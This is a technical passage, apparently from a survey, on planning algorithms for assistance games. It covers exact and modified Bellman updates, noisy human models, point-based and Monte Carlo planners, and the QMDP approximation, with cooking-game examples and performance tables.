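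The previous section counted 64 coordinator plans for a kitchen with one turn left and one portion each of meat and bread already prepared. The modified update leaves four, one for each assistant action. If we ignore the discount and write each plan's values as a vector, with the value for a sandwich first and for soup second, adding bread or doing nothing gives (1, 0), adding tomatoes gives (0, 1) and adding more meat gives (0, 0). The two useful vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are the same as in the previous section.

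The next step back covers the whole two-turn game. With γ = 0.95, a dish finished after two turns is worth 0.95², or 0.9025, which is the maximum value that Malik and colleagues report for their cooking games. Take a plan in which the assistant opens with meat and has a reply ready for each thing the human might do. The following values come from applying the update by hand:

| Her first action | Assistant's reply | Value if she wants a sandwich | Value if she wants soup |
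|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Bread | 0 | 0.95 |
| Nothing | Bread | 0.95 | 0 |
| Bread | Tomatoes | 0 | 0.95 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Each value assumes that she plays the last turn as well as she can. If she waits, for example, the assistant adds one portion of bread and she adds the other, completing a sandwich. The planner takes the maximum of each column and discounts it once more, so the α-vector of the plan is (0.9025, 0.9025). Both dishes are certain to succeed under this plan, and no plan can do better at any belief.

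This is the best pair described earlier, in which waiting signals that the human wants a sandwich. The human has to wait because the assistant would add tomatoes if the human chose bread.

But the assistant doesn't need the signal in this game. If it replies to bread with more bread, the α-vector is still (0.9025, 0.9025), and the assistant now makes meat and then bread unless the human has already spoiled the dish with extra meat. It doesn't need to know which dish she wants, because both contain meat and bread and she can supply the rest herself. So waiting is part of one optimal solution among several, and which one a solver returns depends on how it breaks ties. Signalling matters more when what the assistant should do depends on the goal.

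### How much time the update saves

Malik and colleagues timed both versions of value iteration on games with two ingredients, so that each player had three actions:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

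The modified update was about 60 times faster with two recipes and about 3,500 times faster with three. With more than three recipes, the standard method used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

The measured time grew roughly in line with the number of plans. If these games lasted two turns, each extra recipe would multiply the number of coordinator plans by 3⁴, or 81, and the time rose by a factor of 89. With four recipes there would be about 3.5 billion plans before pruning, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 28 gigabytes.

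With the modified update, extra recipes make each α-vector longer, because it needs an entry for every combination of world state and goal, but they do not add any plans to the unpruned list. Increasing the number of recipes from two to six made the calculation a little over four times longer.

Adding ingredients increases the solving time much more. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. That was still 16 times longer than the slowest two-ingredient game took. Each extra ingredient adds an action for each player and, because the assistant observes the human's actions, a branch at every point in the assistant's plan.

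### The growth that remains

The assistant still needs a reply to every sequence of human actions. If there are no chance events, the number of assistant plans for T turns is

|Aᴿ|^(1 + |Aᴴ| + |Aᴴ|² + … + |Aᴴ|^(T−1))

The number of goals no longer appears, but the horizon is still in an exponent inside an exponent. Before pruning, the counts are:

| Turns | Standard update, 3 actions each, 2 goals | Modified update, 3 actions each, any number of goals | Modified update, 4 actions each, any number of goals |
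|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 531,441 | 81 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3¹³, about 1.6 million | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ | 3⁴⁰, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁵¹ |

A computer that evaluated a billion plans per second would finish the three-turn game with three actions in about two milliseconds, but the four-turn game would take 385 years. In this example, the update effectively makes one more turn feasible, along with a much larger number of goals.

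Pruning reduces the computation below what these counts suggest, but the difficulty of exact planning still limited Malik and colleagues' study with human participants. They wanted to vary the number of turns but could solve the longer games only with an approximate planner. Because they could not be sure how good those solutions were, they kept every game at two turns. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge the exponential improvement but still consider this kind of planning intractable for an assistant that must choose its actions while working with someone.

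The modified update can also speed up approximate planners, and that is where it has had to be used for larger games.

### Planning for a human who makes mistakes

The same update can handle a noisy human. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the actions she might take:

α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ Σₐ π(a | Q) · Q(a; s, θ)

Here π is any rule that turns her Q-values into probabilities, such as the Boltzmann rule or a rule under which she usually takes the best action and occasionally picks one at random. Because the Q-values include the assistant's future replies, she still adapts to its plan. Malik and colleagues say the method needs the same time and memory as it does for a rational human.

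In the kitchen, a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 5 finishes the last turn correctly about 98 per cent of the time if the dish is still possible. For the plan in the earlier table, the noisy update gives an α-vector of about (0.860, 0.876). Without the discount, the chance of success is 95.3 per cent for a sandwich and 97.1 per cent for soup. Soup succeeds slightly more often because the human has two good opening moves, tomatoes and bread, while a sandwich requires her to wait.

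A different plan does better against this human. The assistant opens with bread, replies to meat with tomatoes, and replies to anything else with meat. She now has two good opening moves for each dish: nothing or bread for a sandwich, and tomatoes or meat for soup. The chance of success is 97.1 per cent for either dish. The two plans would be equally good if she were rational, but because she makes mistakes, the assistant has a reason to prefer the plan that gives her more good opening moves.

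The guarantee of optimality is less certain for a noisy human than for a rational one. Malik and colleagues state their theorem before they introduce noise, and their proof relies on the maximum over the human's actions. They don't prove the theorem for the noisy case, which uses an average instead.

A small calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why one is needed. Suppose the human has β = 5 and two options, worth 1 and 0. She picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time, so her expected value is about 0.993. If the worse option's value rises to 0.5, she picks it 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 0.7 per cent, and her expected value falls to about 0.962. Improving one of her options has made her worse off, which can't happen to someone who always picks the best option.

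This matters because the algorithm discards dominated plans after every step. Suppose the assistant has two replies to her worse action, one worth 0 and the other worth 0.5. The solver drops the reply worth 0, because the other is always better once she has taken that action. But the best plan for the whole game uses the reply worth 0, because it makes the worse action less tempting. A solver that prunes in the usual way can therefore miss the optimum. A solver that kept every plan would find it, but could handle only very short games.

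Pruning loses little in a single choice between two options. At β = 5, the human's expected value is at most about 0.056 below that of the better option, so the loss cannot exceed that. The loss can be larger with more options or a lower β, and it can add up over several turns. A designer may not want the plans that pruning removes, because they work by increasing the loss from the human's mistakes. The pruned method is not exact when the human is noisy, though the practical effect may be small.

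### The earlier solution with a noisy human

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already solved small assistance games with a Boltzmann-rational human. They wanted a model closer to what cognitive scientists had found about how people teach. In psychologists' models, a teacher tends to choose examples that will lead the learner to the right conclusion, and the learner expects this. In Fisac and colleagues' model, the human instead wants the task to go well, and she teaches only to the extent that a better-informed assistant will be more useful.

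They also assume that the human sees the assistant's action before choosing her own, because people can often tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving. Each turn then works as follows:

1. The assistant picks the action with the highest expected value under its current belief.
2. The human, who knows that belief or can estimate it, picks each of her actions with probability proportional to exp(β × Q).
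3. The assistant uses these same probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its belief.

Q is difficult to compute because it depends on what the assistant will believe after the human acts. That belief depends on how likely she was to take the action under each goal, which in turn depends on Q. So at every step, the planner has to find a fixed point, where the values and beliefs are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues did this by working backwards over a grid of possible beliefs.

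Malik and colleagues avoid this circular dependence by evaluating one complete assistant plan at a time. Each plan specifies the assistant's reply to every human action, so the planner can compute the human's Q-values without first working out what the assistant would infer. Their method also works with human models other than the Boltzmann rule, and it avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from restricting beliefs to a grid.

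The two methods can also give different answers for a noisy human. In the unpruned version of Malik and colleagues' method, the assistant can commit in advance to a worse reply to discourage a mistake. It can't do this in Fisac and colleagues' version, because there it always takes the best action for its current belief.

### Teaching in a game that requires it

Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld, with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human and the assistant can both chop and slice, but only the assistant can purée or toast. It must purée the tomatoes for soup and must not purée them for salad, so no fixed sequence of actions works for both dishes.

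In one example, the human wants soup but the assistant believes at first that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. An assistant that treats her as acting alone learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. The pragmatic assistant infers that if she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup. The two assistants see the same actions and differ only in how they interpret them.

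With four recipes and an assistant that began by considering them equally likely, the rates of success were:

| Human | She acts as if alone | Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the human's actions are close to random, because a signal is useful only if she sends it reliably. At β = 2.5, the pedagogic human and her assistant succeed about as often as a pair in which the human is perfectly rational but acts as if she had no assistant. At β = 5, they succeed much more often than that pair. In all these simulations, the assistant knows both how the human reasons and how noisy her actions are.

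A consistent convention need not be the obvious one. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. If the assistant brings the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue whenever she wants red. This convention works just as well as the natural one and is also consistent with the equations. People often settle on whichever convention stands out, and Fisac and colleagues expect assistants will need to take this into account.

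Malik and colleagues tested exact solutions with people in a pilot study they call very preliminary. Twelve participants cooked with two virtual assistants, one from the exact pair and one that assumed the human acted alone. The games had two to five recipes. Overall, the assistant from the exact pair did only marginally better (p = 0.08), and its advantage was clear only with five recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

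Participants knew which of the two assistants was designed on the assumption that people would teach it, yet many said they behaved much the same way with both. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This is some evidence that people teach without being prompted, at least when a game lasts two turns, but the sample was small and ten of the participants had a technical background.

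### When the human is uncertain too

Malik and colleagues assume that the human knows the full state of the game. *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) drops this assumption. Both agents may be uncertain about the world, but one of them sees everything the other sees and does. For example, a cook might not be sure whether the bread is stale, but she would see everything her assistant sees and does.

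The better-informed agent can act on its own belief about the world. The other agent has to track a probability distribution over what its partner might believe. Xie and colleagues prove that this belief and this distribution are enough for optimal play. If the agents' combined observations always reveal the true state, the better-informed agent has no uncertainty left, and the method becomes equivalent to that of Malik and colleagues.

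The main computational gain also carries over. The planner can choose the better-informed agent's action separately for each belief that agent might hold, just as it can fill in the human's table row by row. Xie and colleagues show that an update at a single point then takes time polynomial in the number of beliefs, actions and observations involved.

They use this update in a search algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value. The algorithm simulates the game from the known starting point, choosing the actions with the highest upper bound and tightening both bounds as it goes. When the bounds meet, the solution is optimal.

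Xie and colleagues ran the algorithm on six standard Dec-POMDP problems, each lasting ten turns. In the largest, a Mars exploration problem with 256 states, the bounds met after 28 seconds. A version that used a more general but slower update still had a gap between its bounds after 13,196 seconds. The search can reach ten turns, far more than the table of plan counts would suggest, because it skips situations that cannot arise or that no promising plan would lead to. But these problems are small, and none is an assistance game with many possible goals.

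The fastest version also saves memory by keeping only the last few observations of the less-informed agent, which can affect its accuracy. Keeping one or two was enough for near-optimal results on five of the six problems, but the sixth, tiger, needed seven. With some shorter memories, the lower bound was above the upper bound, which is impossible if both are valid.

In the tiger problem, the best value also depended heavily on what the agents could see. It was about 15 when neither agent saw what the other did, 37.5 when one agent saw everything the other did, and 200 when both could see the true state.

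*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to a chain of command, in which each player knows everything that the player below it knows. The paper proves that the planner can choose an action separately for each history a player might have observed, without losing optimality. The computation needed to solve one stage then grows only linearly with the number of players, actions and histories, but the number of histories can still grow exponentially with the number of turns. The proof also assumes that every player maximizes the same value, so it does not restore the guarantee for a noisy human.

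Part of the saving does not depend on one player knowing more than another. In a general Dec-POMDP, a planner can choose the agents' decision rules one after another, even though the agents will carry them out at the same time. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reduces the complexity of an update from doubly exponential to polynomial, but it lengthens the planning horizon because each turn of the game becomes one planning step per agent.

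## Planning from selected beliefs and sampled futures

The modified Bellman update lets a planner handle many more goals, but the number of plans still grows very quickly as a game gets longer, so planners for longer games have to leave something out. Point-based methods consider only some of the beliefs the assistant might hold, and sampling methods consider only some of the ways the game might go. Malik and colleagues adapted a well-known method of each kind to assistance games.

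### Point-based value iteration

An exact solver looks for the best plan at every possible belief, including many that the assistant will never hold. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) describe in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, plans for a limited list of beliefs instead:

1. Start the list with the agent's initial belief.
2. For each belief on the list, find the best plan that takes one action now and then continues with plans from the previous round. Keep the α-vector of that plan and discard the others. This step is called a backup.
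3. Repeat the backup once for every turn of the game.
4. Simulate one step forward from each belief on the list, and add some of the beliefs that result.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when time runs out or the solution is good enough.

In the kitchen example with one turn left, the two useful α-vectors are (1, 0) for a sandwich and (0, 1) for soup. If the list contains only the belief that soup has probability 0.2, the backup keeps (1, 0), which is worth 0.8 at that belief, and drops (0, 1). If the probability of soup is 0.9 when the turn arrives, the remaining plan is worth only 0.1, while the discarded one would have been worth 0.9. If the list also includes the belief 0.9, the planner keeps both vectors and its values are exact at every belief.

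PBVI saves computation by limiting the number of vectors. With four actions, four observations and 100 vectors from the previous step, an exact backup can produce 4 × 100⁴, or 400 million, vectors before pruning. If none were pruned, the next step could produce about 10³⁵. PBVI with 100 beliefs keeps at most 100. Pineau and colleagues used it on problems with about 1,000 states, roughly ten times as many as earlier methods could handle.

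The result depends on which beliefs are on the list. Pineau and colleagues tried five ways of choosing them. Picking beliefs at random from the whole space worked reasonably well with fewer than 20 states but poorly with 100 or more. The other four methods simulate the agent's next step, so they add only beliefs that can arise. One tries every action and keeps whichever new belief is farthest from those already on the list. Malik and colleagues use this rule in their version. The most successful method also considers how likely each belief is to arise and how much it might reduce the error.

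### What the error bound guarantees

Pineau and colleagues prove a limit on how far PBVI's values can be from the optimal ones, and Malik and colleagues give the same limit for their adapted version:

error ≤ (R_max − R_min) ε / (1 − γ)²

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible on one turn. The gap ε is the largest distance between a belief that can arise and the nearest belief on the list, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two beliefs' probabilities. The gap is 0 if the list contains every belief that can arise, and it can never exceed 2.

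With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.1/0.0025, or 40. An agent that earned the maximum reward on every turn would collect only 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee an error of at most 1, ε would have to be at most 0.0025.

The actual error can be far smaller than the bound. In the kitchen example, the two beliefs on the list were 0.2 and 0.9. The belief farthest from them is 0.55, so ε is 0.7, but the error is zero. The formula assumes that, at every step, the missing plan is as good as possible and the plan used in its place is as bad as possible. It also allows for a reward on every turn, whereas a dish earns a reward only once. If the human model is fixed and no plan is worth more than 1, the same proof shows that the error is at most 0.195 in a two-turn game with ε = 0.1.

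Covering the whole space of beliefs evenly soon becomes impractical. Consider a grid of all the beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1. For n goals it contains (n + 9)! / (10! (n − 1)!) points:

| Goals | Points on the grid | Beliefs that spread probability equally over some set of goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 63 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20,030,010 | 1,048,575 |

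Even 20 million points cover the space poorly. If twenty goals are equally likely, each has probability 0.05, and every point on the grid differs from this belief by at least 0.05 for every goal. ε is therefore at least 1, and the bound is at least 400.

A planner that considers only reachable beliefs can do much better than this suggests. Suppose that all goals start out equally likely and that a rational human always takes the same action for the same goal. Each of her actions rules out some goals and leaves the others equally likely, so only the beliefs counted in the last column can arise. A short game reaches only a few of these, since under any one plan a human with four actions can lead the assistant to at most four beliefs after one turn and 16 after two, however many goals there are. The error bound still holds if ε covers only reachable beliefs. But the number of reachable beliefs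 can grow exponentially with the horizon, so in a long game the list will leave most of them out.

### Point-based planning in an assistance game

Malik and colleagues use the modified update in the backup, so the beliefs that can arise depend on the assistant's plan. For example, the plan determines whether the human's waiting signals that she wants a sandwich. The adapted version adds beliefs by simulating her response to the assistant's current plans, so a list built around poor early plans may lack the beliefs that a better plan would produce.

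The backup also becomes harder. In an ordinary POMDP, the planner can choose the best reply to each observation separately, because the replies do not affect how likely the observations are. When the human adapts to the assistant, the replies do affect her actions, so the planner must choose them together. With the red and blue buttons from the previous section, the best reply to one button depends on when she presses it, which depends on the reply to the other. Choosing all the replies at a single belief is the same problem as choosing menus for coloured cards, which is NP-hard. The human's actions are the cards, the α-vectors are the menus, and the goals are the tastes.

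A planner can still try every combination if the human has few actions. With 100 vectors, four human actions give 10⁸ combinations and eight give 10¹⁶. Malik and colleagues' formula chooses each reply separately, as in an ordinary POMDP, and they do not discuss how the replies interact. Their error bound assumes that every backup is exact at the selected beliefs, so it may not apply to a program that chooses replies separately.

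In one experiment, the standard and adapted versions of PBVI each had an hour to solve a cooking game. Both reached the maximum score of 0.9025 with three or four ingredients. The adapted version also reached it with five, six and seven ingredients, while standard PBVI scored 0 with five.

The game was harder with more recipes. With four, the adapted version reached 0.67875 and the standard version 0.45125. Players would earn exactly the standard version's score by making the right dish on the second turn for two of the four recipes. Doing so for three would earn them 0.677, which is very close to the adapted version's score. The adapted planner may therefore still have been failing with one recipe after an hour, although Malik and colleagues do not report the best possible value for that game.

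### Planning by simulation

PBVI prepares for the whole game in advance. An online planner works out only the next action, observes what happens, and then plans again. POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, does this by Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible histories and spends more simulations on the branches that look promising. In an assistance game with a fixed human model, one simulation works as follows:

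1. Draw a goal at random from the assistant's current belief.
2. Choose an action for the assistant, favouring those that have earned high returns or that the search has rarely tried.
3. Draw the human's action from the human model for that goal, and update the world.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. Add it, then finish the game with random actions.
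5. Go back over the visited histories and update the number of visits and the average return of each.

After thousands of simulations, the assistant takes the action with the highest average return. Once the human has also acted, the planner keeps the part of the tree that matches what happened. The goals drawn in the simulations that reached this part form the assistant's new belief.

In step 2, the planner picks the action a with the highest score

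V(h, a) + c √( log N(h) / N(h, a) )

where h is the history so far, V is the average return, N counts visits and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a history 1,000 times. An action with an average of 0.5 over 100 tries scores 0.76. One with an average of 0.4 over only ten tries scores 1.23, so the planner tries that one next.

In the full game there is no fixed human model to draw from. Malik and colleagues therefore have the search learn the human's behaviour as it goes. For every history, goal and human action, it keeps a separate running average of the returns. When a simulation draws soup, the simulated human chooses using only the averages for soup, with an exploration bonus like the one above. After the simulation, the planner updates the average for the action she took:

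new average = old average + (return − old average) / number of tries

Suppose preparing tomatoes for a soup has succeeded in two of four simulations. If it succeeds in the fifth, its average rises from 0.5 to 0.6 (ignoring the discount), and the averages for a sandwich do not change. As the assistant's replies improve, the estimates of each human action's value also improve, and the simulated human gradually adapts to the assistant.

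Each simulation provides information about only one goal. If four goals are equally likely, a search with 30,000 simulations runs about 7,500 for each. With a million goals, most would never be sampled.

### What 30,000 samples achieved

Malik and colleagues compared their version with standard POMCP, which searches over the coordinator's tables, and with FV-POMCP, a variant for teams whose members can all see what the others do. With four recipes and four ingredients, the average values after 30,000 samples were:

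| Planner | Value |
|---|---|
| Adapted POMCP | 0.631 ± 0.221 |
| FV-POMCP | 0.511 ± 0.124 |
| Standard POMCP | 0.429 ± 0.183 |

The adapted version has the highest average, but the spreads overlap, and Malik and colleagues do not report the number of runs. The evidence is clearer in games with two recipes and more ingredients. Standard POMCP did poorly with more than four ingredients, and FV-POMCP did better but varied widely from run to run. With six and seven ingredients, only the adapted version solved the game within 30,000 samples. Malik and colleagues also ran all three methods for 500,000 samples on the six-ingredient game, and the adapted version converged fastest.

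The number of actions explains much of the difference. With seven ingredients and two recipes, the coordinator has 8² × 8 = 512 possible actions on the first turn. If the search divided its 30,000 samples evenly, each action would get about 59, far too few to try all 512 actions on the second turn. In the adapted version, the assistant has eight actions on the first turn, the human has eight actions after each, and the assistant then has eight replies. Dividing the samples evenly among these 512 sequences would still leave about 59 for each reply.

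Random play also finds a reward less often as the number of ingredients grows. With three ingredients, two players acting at random for two turns make a particular sandwich or soup in 12 of 256 cases, or 4.7 per cent. With seven ingredients, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. A longer task can have many more ways to go wrong, and if early simulations produce no reward, the search cannot identify promising branches.

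Malik and colleagues repeated the comparison in a game based on RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover collects rocks. A human and the rover take turns steering it across a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks, and only the human knows how valuable each type of rock is. Once the rover could take more than one step per turn, the other two planners ran out of memory. The adapted version solved the game with two steps per turn for each player within two hours. That is fast enough for planning in advance but far too slow for an assistant that must respond during a task.

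### Ten billion states and very few goals

Malik and colleagues' large cooking game has roughly 10¹⁰ states, about as many as seven ingredients would give if each could be present in any amount from 0 to 26. With two recipes, one α-vector with an entry for each pair of state and recipe would take up 160 gigabytes, ten times the memory of their computer. The planner must therefore have avoided listing all the states. Sampling makes this easy because it generates only the states that come up in a simulation.

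The result shows that the method can work when the visible part of an assistance game is very large. It gives much less evidence of how the method handles uncertainty, because with two recipes the assistant's belief is a single number between 0 and 1, whether the kitchen has 35 states or ten billion.

In a game with ten billion goals, the belief would need ten billion probabilities even if the world had only one state, and 30,000 simulations could sample at most 0.0003 per cent of the goals. The planner would have to generalise from the sampled goals to the rest, but adapted POMCP cannot do this because it keeps separate averages for each goal.

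### Convergence only in the limit

Malik and colleagues prove that, with enough exploration, the values in adapted POMCP converge to the optimal ones, with an average error proportional to log N / N after N visits. For N = 30,000, log N / N is about 0.0003, but the unknown constant multiplying it could be very large. In *DESPOT*, Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) note that POMCP's worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials, exp(exp(…exp(1)…)). To show that this can matter in practice, they designed a problem with only ten states, in which a person crosses a bridge in the dark. POMCP scored −20, while the three other planners they tested all scored −7.4.

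Adapted POMCP may also not always converge to the optimum. Suppose that, in the two-button example, the right object is worth 1 and pressing the button of the matching colour earns another 0.1. The best convention is then for the human to press the button that matches the object she wants, which earns 1.1. If the early simulations settle on the reverse convention, a simulated human who wants red presses blue and earns 1. When she tries the red button, the assistant brings the blue object, because in most earlier simulations where red was pressed the human wanted blue, and she earns only 0.1. Neither player gains by changing alone, so more simulations reinforce the worse convention.

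The proof assumes that the averages become correct once the search has tried every human action often enough. But an action's value depends on the assistant's reply, and the best reply depends on which goals lead the human to take that action. The proof does not appear to rule out a search that settles on the wrong convention. An exact solver avoids this problem because it compares complete plans.

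### Goals that drop out of the belief

POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sampled goals, often called particles. If the true goal is missing from the collection, its probability is zero, and updating by Bayes' rule leaves it at zero. With 1,000 equally likely goals and 500 particles, the chance that a particular goal is missing from the start is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. A goal can also drop out later if the human takes an action that rarely occurred in the simulations for that goal.

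In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), the assistant gives advice and the user decides whether to take it. The assistant knows neither the user's reward function nor her biases, so each simulation in its tree search samples a reward function and a set of biases, then predicts her response with a fixed human model. The search takes into account what the assistant would learn from her response. The assistant can learn more about her from advice that different kinds of user would respond to differently.

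In one experiment, simulated users planned a day trip by choosing among 100 places to visit, which allows about 10³⁰ selections. They differed in their interests and in how much they minded paying for admission. About half also refused to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, users who received advice had significantly better trips than users of the other methods after 18 or more decisions. When the assistant could also change the trip directly, the difference was significant after only eight.

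But the particles could not cover every possible reward function. De Peuter and Kaski found that, late in the trips, all the methods had low uncertainty about the reward but high error. Such errors do less damage when an assistant gives advice than when it acts directly, because a user can ignore a bad suggestion. De Peuter and Kaski think this explains much of their method's advantage. The experiment also used simulated users who behaved as the human model predicted. Real people would sometimes depart from the model in ways that lead the assistant to eliminate the right particles.

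### SARSOP and DESPOT

Researchers have since improved on both PBVI and POMCP. In 2008, Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee introduced SARSOP, a point-based method that concentrates on beliefs the agent would reach under near-optimal plans. DESPOT is an online method like POMCP, but it samples futures differently.

DESPOT first draws a fixed number of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines the outcome of every chance event. It builds a tree with every action the agent could take, but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. Suppose an assistant and a human have five actions each. Over ten turns, there are 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴, possible histories. With 500 scenarios, the tree contains at most 5¹⁰ × 500, or about five billion, of them. That is still too many to build in full, so DESPOT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of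 each branch and expands the tree only where the bounds leave room for improvement.

A plan can do well on 500 scenarios by luck, especially if it has a separate response for each of them. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the size of the plan:

score = average return over the scenarios − λ × number of decision points

The parameter λ controls how strongly the planner favours small plans. Ye and colleagues prove that the number of scenarios needed for a near-optimal result grows only slightly faster than the size of a good plan. If a small plan does well in a game, a few hundred scenarios can be enough. An assistant that needs a different response for each of thousands of goals has no small plan that does well, so it needs many more scenarios for the guarantee to hold.

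With one second of planning per step for the online methods, Ye and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Problem | States | Observations | SARSOP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 3 | 21.47 | 16.80 | 20.93 |
| RockSample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 3 | 21.56 | 18.10 | 21.75 |
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 3 | Failed | 12.23 | 18.64 |
| Laser Tag | 4,830 | About 1.5 million | Failed | −19.58 | −8.45 |
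| Pocman | About 10⁵⁶ | 1,024 | Failed | 294.16 | 317.78 |

SARSOP did well on the smaller problems but ran out of memory on the larger ones. DESPOT matched or beat POMCP on every problem. DESPOT's designers ran this comparison, though, and POMCP's scores on the RockSample problems were lower than Silver and Veness had reported. No problem in the comparison had more than 20 actions. DESPOT samples observations but considers every action, so the coordinator's thousands of tables would be too many for it.

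Malik and colleagues write that their update could easily be added to SARSOP and DESPOT, but they test neither combination. With a fixed human model, DESPOT needs no change because each scenario can include a goal. A human who adapts is harder to handle. DESPOT's simulator has to determine what happens next from the current state, the agent's action and a random number, but the human's action also depends on how the assistant plans to reply. The planner has not yet chosen that reply when it builds the tree. DESPOT would probably need running estimates of the human's values, as in adapted POMCP, and its guarantees would then need a new proof.

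### Online planners from 2025 and 2026

Recent planners look further ahead and handle more actions. Kim and Kurniawati (2025), in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, sample a few futures to great depth and change the policy only gradually between updates. Their bound on the method's loss depends on the average sampling error, whereas the usual bounds depend on the largest error. This helps an online planner, which has time to sample only a small part of the tree and will estimate some branches badly. Their test problems included a helicopter emergency in Corsica that required about 150 planning steps.

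*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) speeds up planning by running many calculations in parallel. On one test problem, its planner did better with 0.05 seconds per step than HyP-DESPOT, a parallel version of DESPOT, did with one second. The planner also avoids listing every action. The planner in *Think Fast and Far* (2026) uses fast motion planning to propose whole sequences of movements, then searches over them. How fast it converges depends on the number of actions it samples, not the number available, and it has handled problems that required looking up to 3,000 steps ahead.

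These planners were built for problems such as navigation, exploration and rescue, and none appears to have been tried on an assistance game. They should work in principle if the human model is fixed, and sampling actions would help in a game with many actions, such as the Minecraft one. The motion planning in *Think Fast and Far* is less likely to carry over, because it needs a space for a robot to move through, and a recipe or a building plan has no obvious equivalent. Deeper search would not solve the problem of lost goals either. In the Minecraft game, a random sample of goals will almost never include the building the human wants, so the assistant needs a belief that can generalize from the parts she has already built.

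## Inferring the goal first and planning as if it will soon be known

The planners described so far use most of their computation to work out how the assistant's belief might change in future turns. Another kind skips this step and needs much less computation. The assistant still updates its belief about the goal after each of the human's actions, but it chooses its own action as if it will learn the goal before it has to choose again. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced this approximation in 1995 under the name QMDP. Roboticists also call it hindsight optimization.

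### One known-goal problem per goal

With a fixed human model and a known goal θ, the assistant has only an MDP to solve. The solution gives Q_θ(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for θ. QMDP averages these values over the belief b:

Q_MDP(b, a) = Σ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a)

The assistant takes the action with the highest average Q_θ across possible goals. This accounts for uncertainty about the goal only when choosing the current action, because each Q_θ is calculated as if later actions will be optimal for θ.

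This takes little computation because the planner solves one fully observed problem for each goal and doesn't consider future beliefs. A four-turn kitchen with three ingredients has 165 world states. With 20 recipes and four assistant actions, the planner needs at most 20 × 165 × 4 × 4 = 52,800 values. For the same kitchen, the modified Bellman update would start with about 10⁵¹ plans before pruning. Adding a recipe adds one MDP, and the number of values no longer grows exponentially with the number of turns.

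QMDP's values are too optimistic because they are calculated as if the assistant could follow the best plan for whichever goal is the true one. No real assistant can do better than that, so these values are an upper bound on the value the assistant can achieve.

### An assistant that never asks

Suppose two goals are equally likely. The assistant can act on one of them, which ends the task and pays 1 if it chose the right goal and 0 if not. It can also ask a question, which costs 0.1 and reveals the goal, or it can wait. The discount factor γ is 0.99. If the human gives no clues of her own, the values are:

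| Action now | Value according to QMDP | Best value it can really lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Ask | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Act | 0.50 | 0.50 |

QMDP values waiting at 0.99 because it assumes that the assistant will know the goal on the next turn and earn 1. The assistant therefore waits. On the next turn its belief is still 50:50, so the calculation gives the same result and the assistant waits again. It earns nothing, whereas an assistant that asked immediately would earn 0.89.

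Under QMDP, asking is always worth exactly 0.1 less than waiting, because the formula assumes the assistant will learn the goal whether it asks or waits. The assistant also waits too long when it is almost sure of the goal. It acts only once one goal has a probability above 0.99, whereas the optimal assistant in this example acts above 0.89.

Now suppose that the human keeps working and that on each turn there is a probability q that something she does reveals her goal. An assistant that waits for this earns

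γq / (1 − γ(1 − q))

At q = 0.5 this is 0.98, and at q = 0.1 it is 0.91. Both are better than asking, which is worthwhile only if q is below about 0.08. An assistant that never asks can therefore do well when the human's own actions are informative, and badly when the human is waiting for the assistant to move.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

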